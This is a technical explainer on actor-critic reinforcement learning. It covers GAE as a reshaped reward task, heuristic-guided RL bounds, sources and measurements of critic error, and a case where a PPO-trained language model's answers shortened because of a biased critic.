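An agent that walks path B expertly, and keeps choosing it although path A returns more, behaves as if B were its goal. This could support a stronger claim than inherited bias, that the critic's biases become the actor's objective when λ is below 1. Part of this claim is an exact identity. The rest depends on how fast the critic changes and on what counts as an objective.

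### Extra rewards that cancel

Reward shaping means adding rewards to a task so that an agent learns it faster, such as a small bonus for each step towards a goal. The danger is that the agent learns to collect the bonuses and neglects the task. Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

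Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this leaves the optimal policy as it was, whatever the potentials are. The proof, which Schulman and colleagues restate, adds up the shaped rewards along an episode at discount γ. Each later state contributes its potential twice, once as a gain on arrival and once as a loss on departure. The loss comes one step later, so the discount shrinks it by a factor γ, which is exactly the factor already on the gain. Only the potential of the starting state is left over:

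Σₗ γˡ × (shaped reward at step t + l) = Σₗ γˡ rₜ₊ₗ − Φ(sₜ)

The leftover is a baseline, so all advantages stay the same.

Suppose the robot at the fork uses its faulty critic as the potential, with 6.55 at the fork, 5 in the hallway and 10 at the dock. When the dock works, the shaped rewards on the left-hand route are −2.05, 4 and 10. Discounted at γ = 0.9, they add up to 9.65, which is the real return of 16.2 minus 6.55. The right turn gives 5 − 6.55 = −1.55. The gap between the two routes is 11.2 with or without shaping. Even a potential of 1,000 in the hallway would leave the gap the same, because the robot would gain 900 on entering and lose 1,000 a step later, which is worth 900 after discounting.

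### The same rewards at a steeper discount

Those three shaped rewards are the robot's TD errors, because shaped rewards always equal TD errors when the critic is the potential. GAE sums them with weights (γλ)ˡ, so Schulman and colleagues describe it as the return of a shaped task with the steeper discount γλ.

At that discount, the gain and the loss no longer cancel. With λ = 0.95, the robot would still gain 900 on entering the hallway rated 1,000, but the loss one step later would count for only 0.855 × 1,000 = 855, leaving 45 in the score of the left turn.

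The 2015 paper justifies this with a response function, the amount by which taking an action now changes the expected reward l steps later. In a task with delayed rewards, the response is spread over many steps, and a steep discount would remove most of it. Shaping with the true values moves the whole response to the present. For the robot, true values of 6.55, 9 and 10 make the shaped rewards of the left-hand route average 1.55, 0 and 0, so the turn receives all its credit at once and the steep discount removes none of it. The faulty critic spreads the credit out again, as −2.05 for the turn and +4 a step later, so the steep discount shrinks a correction that the estimate needed in full. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, TD errors more than about 17 steps away have little influence on the score.

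### The critic's predictions as rewards

Each later prediction has the same net weight in GAE as its error has in the error formula. Collecting the terms accordingly turns GAE into an ordinary return:

Âₜ = Σₗ (γλ)ˡ [rₜ₊ₗ + γ(1 − λ)V(sₜ₊ₗ₊₁)] − V(sₜ)

The sum is the sampled return of a changed task. Its states, actions and transitions are those of the original. Its reward is r + γ(1 − λ)V(s′), its discount is γλ, and V(sₜ) serves as a baseline. For the robot's left turn at λ = 0.95, with a working dock, the terms are:

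| Step | Real reward | Added reward (0.045 × prediction for the next state) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 0.225 | 1 |
| Walk on | 0 | 0.45 | 0.855 |
| Plug in | 20 | 0 | 0.731 |

The weighted sum is 15.23, and subtracting 6.55 gives 8.68, the score that the TD errors gave.

The added reward is the sum of γ(1 − λ)Vπ(s′) and γ(1 − λ)e(s′), where e(s′) = V(s′) − Vπ(s′) is the critic's error. The first term exactly offsets the steeper discount, so with a perfect critic every action has the same advantage in the changed task as in the original. The second term turns the critic's bias into a reward. At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, an actor that enters a state the critic overrates by 1 receives a bonus of about 0.05. The discounted total of these bonuses is the distortion D in the error formula.

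The steeper discount keeps an actor from gaining by staying in a highly rated state to collect the bonus forever. The bonuses add up in the same way as the errors on a plateau, so their total never exceeds the critic's rating of the states.

### Solving the changed task on purpose

*Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) uses the same reshaped task in a separate method. Its heuristic h is a guess at the best value any policy could achieve from each state, and may come from an engineer's knowledge or from logged data. The agent acts in the original task but trains on the reward r + γ(1 − λ)h(s′) with discount γλ. At λ = 1 this is the original problem. At λ = 0 each state is a one-step problem in which the heuristic estimates all the reward after that step. Short problems need fewer samples, and the method raises λ towards 1 during training so that the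 heuristic guides the agent early on and then gradually loses its influence.

Their main theorem splits the performance that a policy π loses into two parts. Let V\* be the best achievable value in the original task, and let Ṽ\* and Ṽπ be the best value and the policy's value in the reshaped one. Let d₀ be the distribution of starting states and dπ the discounted average distribution of the states that π visits. Then

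V\*(d₀) − Vπ(d₀) = regret + bias

regret = λ[Ṽ\*(d₀) − Ṽπ(d₀)] + (1 − λ)/(1 − γ) × [Ṽ\*(dπ) − Ṽπ(dπ)]

bias = [V\*(d₀) − Ṽ\*(d₀)] + γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γ) × E[h(s′) − Ṽ\*(s′)]

where the average E runs over the states that π moves into. Regret is the loss from solving the reshaped task badly, and it's zero for a policy that solves it perfectly. Bias is the loss because the reshaped task was the wrong one to solve.

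The robot example can be used to check the formula, with the faulty critic as the heuristic. At λ = 0, the best policy in the reshaped task turns right, because right is worth 5 there and left is worth 4.5. The robot then collects 5 where 8.1 was possible. Regret is zero, so the bias of 8.1 − 5 = 3.1 accounts for the entire loss. At λ = 0.95, the best policy turns left and loses nothing. Its bias has a term of +0.18, because the fork's value is too low in the reshaped task, and a term of −0.18, because the heuristic is 4 too low in the hallway. These terms correctly cancel, since a distorted reward causes no loss unless it changes the best action.

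Cheng and colleagues also prove that adding a constant to h changes neither term. They conclude that only the relative ordering of the states matters, which goes further than the theorem. Halving all of the robot's true values would keep the states in order, yet at λ = 0 the left turn would drop from 8.1 to 4.05 and the robot would turn right for the 5. What the theorem protects is the differences between states. (It also assumes tasks without an end, so it doesn't cover offsets that favour staying in an episode.)

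If h lies within ε of V\* everywhere, up to a constant, their bound on the bias is ε × (1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)², which is about 35ε with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95. The bound is loose, because it equals ε at λ = 1, where the true bias is zero. Bounding the two terms of the bias separately gives 2γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γ) × ε, which is 9.9ε at the same settings and zero at λ = 1. Small errors in a heuristic can still produce a bias ten times their size, because the agent can encounter them again at every step.

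### When a wrong heuristic does no harm

Another bound in the same paper treats overestimates and underestimates separately. The bias is at most γ(1 − λ) times the sum of two terms: how far h falls below V\* along the best policy's path, summed with discount γλ, and how far h exceeds Ṽ\* along the learned policy's path, summed with discount γ. With the default settings, these discounts correspond to horizons of about 17 and 100 steps, so overestimates accumulate over more steps.

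Cheng and colleagues call a heuristic improvable if, in every state, some action satisfies r + γE[h(s′)] ≥ h(s). In other words, the heuristic never promises more than one good step followed by its own next promise can deliver. An improvable heuristic never exceeds Ṽ\*, at any λ, so the overestimation term drops out of the bound. The value function of any policy qualifies, however poor the policy, because the policy's own actions deliver what the function promises. The critic that overrates path B doesn't qualify. It predicts 1.3 in the last state of the path, where no action can bring more than 0.8. (Classical search algorithms such as A\* need the reverse, a heuristic that never underestimates the best value.)

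An improvable heuristic can still lead an agent to a worse policy, as the paper's example shows. An agent starts in state 3 of a row of ten and can move left or right until it reaches either end, where the episode stops. The paper reports that the best policy at γ = 0.9 always goes right, but that an agent that halves its discount and uses no heuristic becomes short-sighted and settles for a worse policy. Cheng and colleagues then try two heuristics, a "bad" one, which is the value function of that short-sighted policy, and a "good" one, which is the value function of an agent that moves at random. The random agent earns even less from state 3 than the short-sighted one, but its values rise and fall along the row as the best values do. With the good heuristic, the agent finds the best policy from the start state at a λ of 0.5 or less. With the bad one, it fails at 0.5 and is certain to succeed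 only as λ approaches 1.

Both heuristics are value functions of real policies, so both are improvable. The bad one misleads through underestimation, which the condition doesn't rule out.

The rewards printed with the example don't reproduce it and are probably a misprint. They are 0.1 for stepping left from state 2, −0.2 for stepping right from state 4, 0.1 for stepping right from state 5, and 0 for every other move. With these numbers, always going right from state 3 earns −0.18 + 0.081 = −0.099, while going left earns 0.09. Crossing to state 5 and then moving back and forth between 5 and 6 is better than either, since it collects 0.1 every other step and earns about 0.246. The lesson about the two heuristics depends on the shape of the values along the row, so it doesn't need these figures.

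In simulated robot tasks, agents often learned better when trained on the reshaped task. Cheng and colleagues added their method to soft actor-critic, another widely used algorithm, and ran 30 random seeds per setting. On a reaching task with sparse rewards, the plain algorithm and a version with potential-based shaping both did poorly, while training on the reshaped task led to the best performance much faster. On a hopping robot, a nearly constant λ of 0.95 did best, and performance fell when λ rose above 0.98. On a swimming robot, the method may have settled on a worse local optimum. The heuristics were sensible, either fitted to the returns of partly trained policies or built from the distance to the goal. The results are evidence that agents follow the reshaped reward, and that following it helps when the heuristic is good.

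### From a changed reward to an objective

The score the actor receives for an action is a sampled return in the changed task, whose reward includes the critic's errors. Because the actor reinforces actions according to these returns, it optimizes for that reward. It therefore optimizes for the critic's errors in proportion to 1 − λ.

The first two steps are algebra. Objections to the third come from the way actor-critic training differs from solving one fixed task.

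The changed task is well defined within a batch, because the critic is frozen while the agent computes the advantages. PPO refits the critic after every batch, so the reward γ(1 − λ)V(s′) and the task it defines change each time, and a bias in the critic may be gone after ten updates.

*Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) proposes that agents could choose goals by their expected prediction error, the sum of future TD errors discounted by γ. That sum simplifies to the true value of a state minus the critic's prediction, so maximizing it is the same as maximizing value only if the prediction is frozen or changes slowly. If the critic keeps up with the agent, the prediction errors shrink to zero and the agent loses its incentive to pursue the goal. The bonus γ(1 − λ)e(s′) likewise gives the actor an incentive only while e(s′) is nonzero.

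### Whether the update is the gradient of anything

Even with a fixed critic, the changed task would not fully be the actor's objective. If it were, the update would weight a state reached after t steps by (γλ)ᵗ, so at the default settings the hundredth step would count for about 0.2% as much as the first. PPO gives both steps equal weight. It also collects its states in the original task, even though the actor's scores come from the changed one.

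This mismatch is older than GAE. The gradient of discounted reward contains a factor γᵗ on each step, which practical algorithms omit. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) proved that the update without this factor is not, in general, the gradient of any function. They also found that all eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular software library leave the factor out, and that only one of the eight papers acknowledges the omission.

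Their counterexample carries over to GAE almost unchanged. An agent makes two choices in a row, each with its own parameter, and earns 1 if it makes the right choice both times. A wrong first choice ends the episode. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of choosing rightly, each a logistic function of its parameter θ₁ or θ₂, and let γ = 1. Suppose a frozen critic predicts v after a right first choice. The expected updates are

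for θ₁: p₁(1 − p₁) × [(1 − λ)v + λp₂]

for θ₂: p₁ × p₂(1 − p₂)

If these were the two slopes of a single smooth function, the derivative of the first with respect to θ₂ would equal the derivative of the second with respect to θ₁. The first of these derivatives is λ × p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂), and the second is the same expression without the λ, so they are equal only at λ = 1. The prediction v appears in neither derivative, so the mismatch remains with any frozen critic, even one that is accurate for the current policy. Setting v = 0 gives Nota and Thomas's case, with λ in place of their discount.

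If the critic tracks the policy perfectly, v = p₂ at all times. The first update then becomes p₁(1 − p₁)p₂, and the two updates are the slopes of p₁p₂, the chance of earning the reward. This example therefore counts against the strong form of the claim, because the updates don't climb any function when the critic is frozen and its biases persist, and they climb the true objective when the critic keeps up.

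The missing objective function matters because the actor can end up with the worst policy even by the standard of the changed task, as an example from Nota and Thomas shows. One parameter controls the choice in every state, so the agent chooses the first action with the same probability p throughout. Always choosing the first action brings +1, then −2, then +100. Always choosing the second brings −1, then +2, then −100. With a discount of 0, which for GAE corresponds to λ = 0 and a critic stuck at zero, each choice gets credit only for its immediate reward. The first state pushes p up by 2p(1 − p) and the second pushes it down by 4p(1 − p), so the agent drifts towards always choosing the second action, for a total of −99, the worst available. It also gets the worst result on the changed task, −1, because from the start state that task counts only the first reward. Finding the policy that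 maximizes the changed reward therefore wouldn't predict the agent's behaviour.

The conflict arises because the two states share a parameter. If each state had its own parameter and the critic were frozen, the best action in one state of the changed task would never conflict with the best action in another, and how often the agent visits each state would affect only how fast it learns there. It would then be accurate enough to treat the changed task as an objective. Neural networks fall between these cases because they share parameters across all states but have a great many of them, so Nota and Thomas consider the conflict realistic.

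They also limit what follows from their theorem. Within one batch, with data and advantages fixed, PPO's clipped formula is an ordinary function and the algorithm does climb its gradient. An update can also improve an objective without being its gradient. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) accepts that the update has no objective of its own and treats it as a biased approximation to the gradient of total, undiscounted reward. On that view, an actor trained with λ below 1 is still being trained on the real task, but with an error in the direction of its updates. The same numbers would also fit an actor with a settled objective of its own, but that actor would stay as it was when the critic improved, whereas an approximation would get better. An actor still in training with a critic that learns should improve as the approximation would.

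The theory of reshaped tasks also depends on where the data comes from. In Cheng and colleagues' 2021 theorem, part of the regret depends on dπ, the states that the learned policy visits in the original task, so the agent has to collect experience there. Geng, Pacchiano and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Offline RL by Blending Heuristics*, found that this analysis does not hold for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. They justified the same reshaping with a new proof, in which the discount varies from one transition to the next. Their method improved four existing algorithms by 9% on average over 27 datasets. It relies more on the heuristic along recorded episodes with high returns, where the heuristic is likely to be close to the best value.

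### The best value and the current value

The theorem about regret and bias also compares h with V\*, the value of the best policy, whereas a critic estimates the value of the current policy. If the theorem were applied directly, even a perfect critic would count as biased. Early in training the current policy is poor, so its true values lie far below V\*. The chain shows what can follow, because its bad heuristic gives the exact values of a short-sighted policy.

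But GAE with a perfect critic has no inherited bias at any λ. This is compatible with the theorem, which measures how far an agent ends up from the best policy if it fully solves the reshaped task while h stays fixed. In PPO, the actor takes only a small step before the critic starts to estimate the new policy. For the agent in the chain, the refitted critic's values would reflect each improvement, and the next reshaped task would be built from those values.

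If the critic is right about the current policy, solving each reshaped task completely gives a policy at least as good as the current one. The current policy earns Vπ in the reshaped task, so the best policy there earns at least Vπ from every state. That policy's real return is at least as high as its reshaped return, because the reshaped task values part of its future at what the current policy would have earned. This guarantee doesn't hold when the critic is wrong.

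The improvable condition helps distinguish kinds of critic error. A critic that lags behind and gives the exact values of an earlier policy is improvable. It can hold the actor back by undervaluing states that the new policy handles better, but it can't predict more reward than any policy could collect. A critic network that generalizes badly can make that error, as on path B, and only errors of this kind can lead the actor to pursue rewards that don't exist.

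### How long an error has to last

In each update, the actor in expectation reinforces actions as if entering state s′ brought an extra reward of γ(1 − λ)e(s′). Whether the effects of these updates add up to something like a lasting objective depends on how long the critic's errors keep the same sign.

In the two-path example with 20 steps and λ = 0.95, the critic's error of 0.5 gives path B a score of 1.11, against 1.0 for path A. If the error halves with each update, B's score falls to 0.96 by the second update, so the actor is updated in the wrong direction only once. If the error shrinks by 10% per update, this happens five times, and at 1% per update it happens about 45 times.

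The damage can outlast the critic's error. For a choice between two actions, the expected update contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability of taking path A. That factor is 0.25 when the actor takes each path half the time, but 0.0099 if 45 pushes have brought p down to 0.01. Once the critic has become accurate, the same advantage therefore moves the actor's parameter back 25 times more slowly. During that time, the actor keeps choosing the path that the critic used to overrate, even though the critic now correctly gives the other path a higher value.

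## Where critic errors come from, and the critic's own lambda

How long a critic error lasts depends mostly on its cause. Some errors fade as the agent keeps visiting the states involved, so an actor that inherits them is misled only temporarily. Others remain no matter how much experience the agent collects, and only these can affect the actor like a permanent extra reward.

### Errors that further visits correct

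A critic's first predictions have nothing to do with the task. For a simulated robot, the critic is usually a neural network with random weights. For a language model, engineers usually copy the model itself (or the reward model, if they have one) and replace the layer that outputs words with one that outputs a single number, as *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) describes. The copied part already encodes a lot about text, but the new layer has learned nothing about reward.

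Each visit to a state gives the critic evidence against its starting error, so the error fades wherever the agent keeps going. But the actor may learn from the critic before the error fades and stop visiting the state, as the robot did when it learned to turn right and the hallway's value stayed at 5. One precaution is to train the critic first while the actor stays frozen, as *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) does with its language-model critics.

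Lag produces errors throughout training. The true values change with every update to the actor, but the critic has been trained only on data from earlier policies. If the policy is improving, the critic's values tend to be too low. Further visits to a state correct this error too, but each actor update adds more, so it disappears only when the actor stops changing.

A test by Shan and colleagues shows how closely values depend on the actor. They gave GPT-5 partial solutions to mathematics problems, written by a model with 8 billion parameters, and asked how likely that model was to finish correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5's estimates had a mean squared error of 0.164, which fell to 0.129 when the prompt described the smaller model's size and average score. A critic with only 8 billion parameters, trained on the actual results, reached 0.051. GPT-5 was better at mathematics, but the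 task was to predict what a particular weaker model would do next.

### Errors that further visits leave in place

Some critics can't tell certain states apart, either because their input lacks the information or because the network is too limited to use it. Such a critic predicts an average of their values.

This can produce the error in the two-path example, where the critic rated path B at 1.3 although it returns 0.8. Suppose half of all episodes begin at the fork between A and B, and the other half begin on a path C, which returns 1.8. The critic can't distinguish the later states of B from those of C. If the actor always chooses B, the critic's training data contains B and C equally often, and the prediction with the lowest squared error is (0.8 + 1.8)/2 = 1.3 for both. On paths of 20 steps at λ = 0.95, that error is large enough to keep the actor choosing B. More data only moves the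 critic's estimate closer to 1.3. If the actor chose B less often, C would have more weight in the average and the overestimate would grow.

Theoretical work cited in *Le Critique* shows that a critic with access to information hidden from the actor can avoid errors of this kind.

A language model's state is the whole text so far, so two different states never have identical inputs, but the critic network may still be unable to compute the difference. Shan and colleagues tested this by freezing an 8-billion-parameter actor, which removes lag, and training critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success. They trained each size with ten random seeds until the error settled. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones, and at every size the error varied sharply with the seed.

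Their explanation is that a standard critic computes its score in one pass through the network, which limits how many sequential steps it can compute, whereas judging whether a half-finished proof will succeed may take many. Critics that wrote out their reasoning before giving a score had lower errors at every size and improved as they grew. But such a limit would hold every seed back equally, so the spread between seeds suggests that training also gets stuck. Marchesini and Amato (2023), in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, report this for control tasks, where critics settled in local optima and fitted the actual returns poorly. Searching among slightly altered copies of the critic found better ones, and the agents then earned more reward.

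### Overfitting to the latest batch

A critic can also fit chance outcomes in its data. Suppose the robot reaches the dock four times in one batch and the dock works three times. A critic that fits the batch exactly will predict 15 at the dock, where the true value is 10. After the next four visits it may predict 5. Further visits replace this error with a new one. Because the errors vary in sign, they add noise to the actor's updates without pushing it steadily in one direction.

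PPO makes many passes over each batch, which encourages overfitting. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) tested a set-up in which the critic went over each batch of 2,048 steps ten times. Schulman and colleagues limited how far the critic's predictions could move in one update, to keep the critic from overfitting to the most recent data. They also updated the actor before the critic, so that a critic already fitted to a batch never scored the actions in it.

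Critic errors caused by lucky returns can last longer if training repeats the same few problems. A language-model critic may memorize that a problem usually ends in success, and a similar solution on the next visit will seem to confirm this. The risk increases with the information the critic receives. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* found that a critic with access to the reference answer fitted returns better, but that the actor's test accuracy peaked earlier on a small dataset.

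### Training a critic on its own predictions

The remaining source of error is the training target, the number that the critic learns to match in each state. The sampled return would be an obvious choice. Many PPO programs instead add the advantage estimate to the critic's old prediction:

target(sₜ) = V(sₜ) + Âₜ

Ilyas and colleagues describe training the critic toward Âₜ + V(sₜ) as the typical method. It is convenient because the backward loop has already computed Âₜ. Adding V(sₜ) cancels the baseline inside Âₜ, so the target is an estimate of the state's value that mixes real rewards with the critic's predictions for later states. At λ = 1 the target is the sampled return, and at λ = 0 it is one reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state.

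The actor lambda is the λ in the advantages that the actor learns from, and the critic lambda is the λ in the critic's training targets. A program that computes Â once and uses it for both gives them the same value, which then controls both how much the actor relies on the critic and how much the critic relies on its own estimates. Computing Â twice, once with each λ, allows the two values to differ. The language-model methods VC-PPO and VAPO do this with a critic lambda of 1.

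Taking the average of the target and subtracting the true value gives the error that the critic learns:

E[target(s)] − Vπ(s) = γ(1 − λ) Σₗ (γλ)ˡ E[e(sₗ₊₁) | s]

where sₗ₊₁ is the state l + 1 steps after s, and λ is the critic lambda. This is the distortion D from the actor's error formula, averaged over the actions the policy takes. The error at s itself is absent, so a wrong prediction does not directly preserve itself. It survives through the states that follow.

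The robot's critic is wrong only in the hallway, where it predicts 5. At a critic lambda of 0, the fork's target is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 after a left turn and 5 after a right turn, so the fork's value falls from the correct 6.55 to 4.75. The same update corrects the hallway's value, because the dock's value was already correct, but correcting the fork's value takes another update. At a critic lambda of 0.95, the fork's value falls only to 6.46, and at 1 it does not change on average.

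### How slowly the errors fade

In a long episode, errors can pass from state to state many times. Suppose the critic is too high by the same amount in every state of a task that never ends, and that it fits its targets exactly at each update. The share of the error left after one update is then

κ = γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ)

With γ = 0.99 and a critic lambda of 0, κ is 0.99, so the error takes 69 updates to halve. At a lambda of 0.95, κ is 0.83 and the error halves in about four updates. At a lambda of 1, κ is 0 and a single update removes the error.

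The critic's lag grows by the same rule. If each actor update raises the true values by d, the lag after each update is the newest d plus a share κ of the previous lag, so it settles at d/(1 − κ). With d = 0.01, the critic ends up 1.0 too low at a critic lambda of 0, 0.06 too low at 0.95, and 0.01 too low at 1.

When the only reward comes at the end of an episode and γ = 1, the critic's errors are corrected from the last state backward, because the last state's target is the reward itself. Each update moves the correction back 1/(1 − λ) steps on average, where λ is the critic's lambda. Reaching a state 1,000 steps before the end takes 1,000 updates at λ = 0, about 50 at 0.95 and about 10 at 0.99. A neural network may need more or fewer updates, because changing its prediction for one state also changes its predictions for similar states.

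A critic error that fades slowly does no harm when it is the same for every action, as with the slow critic in Su and colleagues' chain. A high critic lambda therefore matters most when some actions lead to states the critic has learned about and others lead to states it hasn't.

Sampled returns are noisy, so a critic trained on them needs more data to learn the average return and is more likely to fit the noise in a small batch.

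### The bound for linear critics

The bootstrapping errors described so far are all temporary. They become permanent when the critic also cannot represent the true values. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) proved an upper bound on the permanent error in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*.

Their critic is linear, meaning that its prediction is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state. The policy is fixed as well, and the critic learns from one endless run of experience. They measure error as an average over states, weighted by how often the agent visits each one. Under these conditions, with suitable step sizes, the critic's weights converge for any critic lambda from 0 to 1, and

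final error ≤ (1 − γλ)/(1 − γ) × smallest error that any choice of weights could achieve

The factor equals 1/(1 − κ). Let E be the final error and B the smallest error the features allow. Bootstrapping passes on at most κE, and the limits of the features add at most B. So E ≤ B + κE, which gives E ≤ B/(1 − κ).

A footnote in the paper credits V. Papavassiliou with a tighter factor. The two contributions are at right angles to each other in the geometric sense, so their squares add: E² ≤ B² + κ²E². That gives

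(1 − γλ)/√((1 − γ)(1 + γ − 2γλ))

With γ = 0.99, the figures are:

| Critic lambda | Share of a uniform error left after one update (κ) | Factor in the 1997 theorem | Tighter factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 100 | 7.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.83 | 5.95 | 1.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.99 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The factor of 100 greatly overstates the permanent error from one-step bootstrapping, since the same theorem's conditions guarantee a factor of at most about 7. At the usual λ of 0.95, this error is at most 1.8 times the best achievable error.

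If some choice of weights gives the true values exactly, B is zero, and the critic converges to the true values at any lambda. Bootstrapping therefore multiplies the error due to limited capacity but adds no permanent error of its own. The theorem weights errors by visits, so it also allows large errors in states that the agent rarely reaches.

The theorem doesn't cover PPO, whose critic is a neural network and whose policy keeps changing. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a nonlinear critic whose predictions grow without limit when it bootstraps, although they call the example somewhat contrived and leave open whether the same could happen with ordinary neural networks. As a reason to use a critic lambda below 1, their conference paper *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* points to many experiments since 1988 suggesting that it often makes learning much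 faster.

In 2015, Schulman and colleagues tried training the critic on sampled returns and on targets with the same λ as the actor's advantages. They noticed no difference in performance, but report this only in a footnote, without figures. The result is plausible for simulated robots, which receive a reward at every step, in runs of up to 1,000 updates, because at λ = 0.95 a uniform error halves every four updates. It is weak evidence about long answers with a single reward at the end. In *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO*, Shao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) also question how much a critic λ of 1 helps if the network can't represent the values.

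### Measurements of critic accuracy

Measuring critic error requires the true values, which researchers usually estimate by running the policy many times from the same state. Ilyas and colleagues did a version of this in 2018 for simulated robots trained with PPO and its predecessor TRPO, at γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95. Even on fresh data, their critics' predictions closely matched the training targets, but they were off by about 50% compared with actual returns.

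The targets partly explain this. At λ = 0.95, a target consists largely of the critic's own earlier predictions, so a critic can match it and still be far from the true value. Overfitting probably contributed too, because the error against actual returns was quite small on the training data. The critics were still useful, since agents without any baseline earned almost ten times less reward.

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested the critic of a 7-billion-parameter language model as the model learned to solve competition mathematics problems. For each step of a solution, they had the model write 256 continuations and took the share of correct ones as the true value. They counted a prediction as accurate if it was within 0.05 of this value. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to 65%. Their proposed replacement for the critic, averaging the results of a few extra continuations (nine by default),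 scored 70% to 90%. The test is slightly harsh because 256 samples leave some noise in the "true" value. When the real chance of success is 50%, even a perfect critic would miss the 0.05 margin about 11% of the time.

Kazemnejad and colleagues also gave the critic five possible next steps from the same state and checked whether it scored the best one highest. For most of training, it did little better than chance, which is 20%. This test is more relevant to the actor than the first, because the actor inherits only the critic's errors in the differences between actions. The critic's errors also grew towards the end of each solution. They suggest that opening steps resemble the training data closely enough for memorization to work, while later steps are too varied.

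The standard check, explained variance, would not have revealed any of this. It measures the share of the variation in returns that the critic accounts for, and it was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained critic. But much of the variation in returns can come from some problems being easier than others. A critic that recognizes easy problems gets a high explained variance, and that knowledge cancels out of the actor's update.

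Shan and colleagues ran a similar ranking test in 2026. They compared a standard critic with one that reasons before it answers, using the average result of many continuations as the true value of each candidate:

| Candidate next passages | Guessing | Standard critic picks the best | Reasoning critic picks the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

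The standard critic did better than chance here but chose wrongly between two candidates 40% of the time. Its mean squared error was 0.067 on problems like those it had trained on and 0.131 on an easier set. The error was lower on two harder sets, at 0.052 and 0.058, perhaps because an actor that nearly always fails is easy to predict. Shan and colleagues argue that standard critics get worse as the actor moves away from its starting point, and that this is why PPO with such a critic lost some of its lead over critic-free methods during training. Their test changed the problems, not the actor, so it supports this explanation only indirectly.

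*Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses the critic in place of the final reward. The method cuts an earlier solution at a random point, has the actor write 16 continuations of up to 10,000 tokens, and scores each by the critic's prediction at its end. This amounts to an actor lambda of 0, with a whole passage as a single action. The critic learns to match the average of the 16 scores, so both the actor and the critic train on the critic's predictions.

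At step 80 of training, they compared the critic's estimates with the results of complete solutions for 256 problems on which it had already passed an accuracy check. Its prediction at the cutting point was off by 0.211 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the average of the 16 scores was off by only 0.065. The second figure understates the critic's error, because a continuation that finished within 10,000 tokens received its real reward. For 91 of the 256 problems, every continuation did so, and the error was exactly zero. Over the other 165, the average error was about 0.10.

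The accuracy check was essential to the method. Wen and colleagues used the critic's scores only for problems on which its last recorded error was small and the actor had found at least one correct solution. When they dropped this condition and used the critic on every problem, the actor's test score fell from 13.6% to 13.1% over ten steps. A comparable run that kept the condition had reached 15.3% by then, using the critic on only 18% of problems. They also let a quarter of the groups on problems that passed the check run to the end, so that the critic kept receiving real rewards. Without these complete runs, training was slightly less stable and peaked at 18.7% instead of 20.6%. That loss is smaller than one might expect when a critic trains on its own predictions, though the critic still received real rewards from all the problems that had not passed the check.

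### Actors that learn only from a critic

Many off-policy methods, which learn from stored experience of earlier policies, train the actor without sampled returns. Their critic predicts a value for each action in a state, and the actor moves towards the action with the highest prediction. This favours actions that the critic overrates. Suppose ten actions are all worth 1 and the critic predicts either 0.5 or 1.5 for each, at random with equal probability. The highest prediction will be 1.5 in all but one case in 1,024. If the critic then bootstraps from that prediction, the overestimate spreads to earlier states. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, showed that such overestimation occurs in actor-critic methods and proposed training two critics and bootstrapping from the lower prediction. Schulman and colleagues chose a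 critic that scores only states, partly because it is easier to learn and partly because it lets λ bring in sampled returns. PPO's critic learns from the actions the policy took, not the highest-rated ones, so its errors have no built-in tendency to be too high.

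## Language models that learned to stop too early

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case of inherited bias. A team at ByteDance trained a language model on competition mathematics, and its answers got shorter while its scores fell, even though nothing in the reward favoured short answers. The critic had started as a copy of another network, and its errors in valuing unfinished text led the actor to stop early.

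### Training with the default settings

The actor was Qwen2.5 32B, a 32-billion-parameter model. It had learned from a few dozen examples to write out its reasoning (a "chain of thought", the CoT of the title) before answering. It trained on past problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and some constructed ones, and the team tested it on recent AIMEs. A rule-based verifier checked only the final answer and gave 1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong.

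As in earlier language-model training, the team set λ to 0.95 and started the critic from a reward model, a network that learns to score finished answers. Answer length and test scores both dropped as training began, and plain PPO ended at 5.6% on AIME. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same company, reports the same declines in its own plain PPO run, where the model ended up answering without any reasoning.

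### The climbing critic

Yuan and colleagues argued that the shortening had to come from the advantages, since the verifier's reward was unlikely to depend on length. They plotted the critic's predictions and the actor's advantages against token position and found that earlier tokens had more inflated advantages.

Yuan and colleagues trace the inflated advantages to how reward models learn. A reward model learns to score an answer only at its last token, so it tends to give unfinished text a low score, and a lower one the less finished the text is. A critic also has to be right about unfinished text, but the critic copied from the reward model made predictions that started low and climbed as the answer went on. Climbing predictions push up each TD error, and GAE adds these errors together, so early tokens end up with the largest surplus. They say the model then favours early tokens, which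 shortens its answers.

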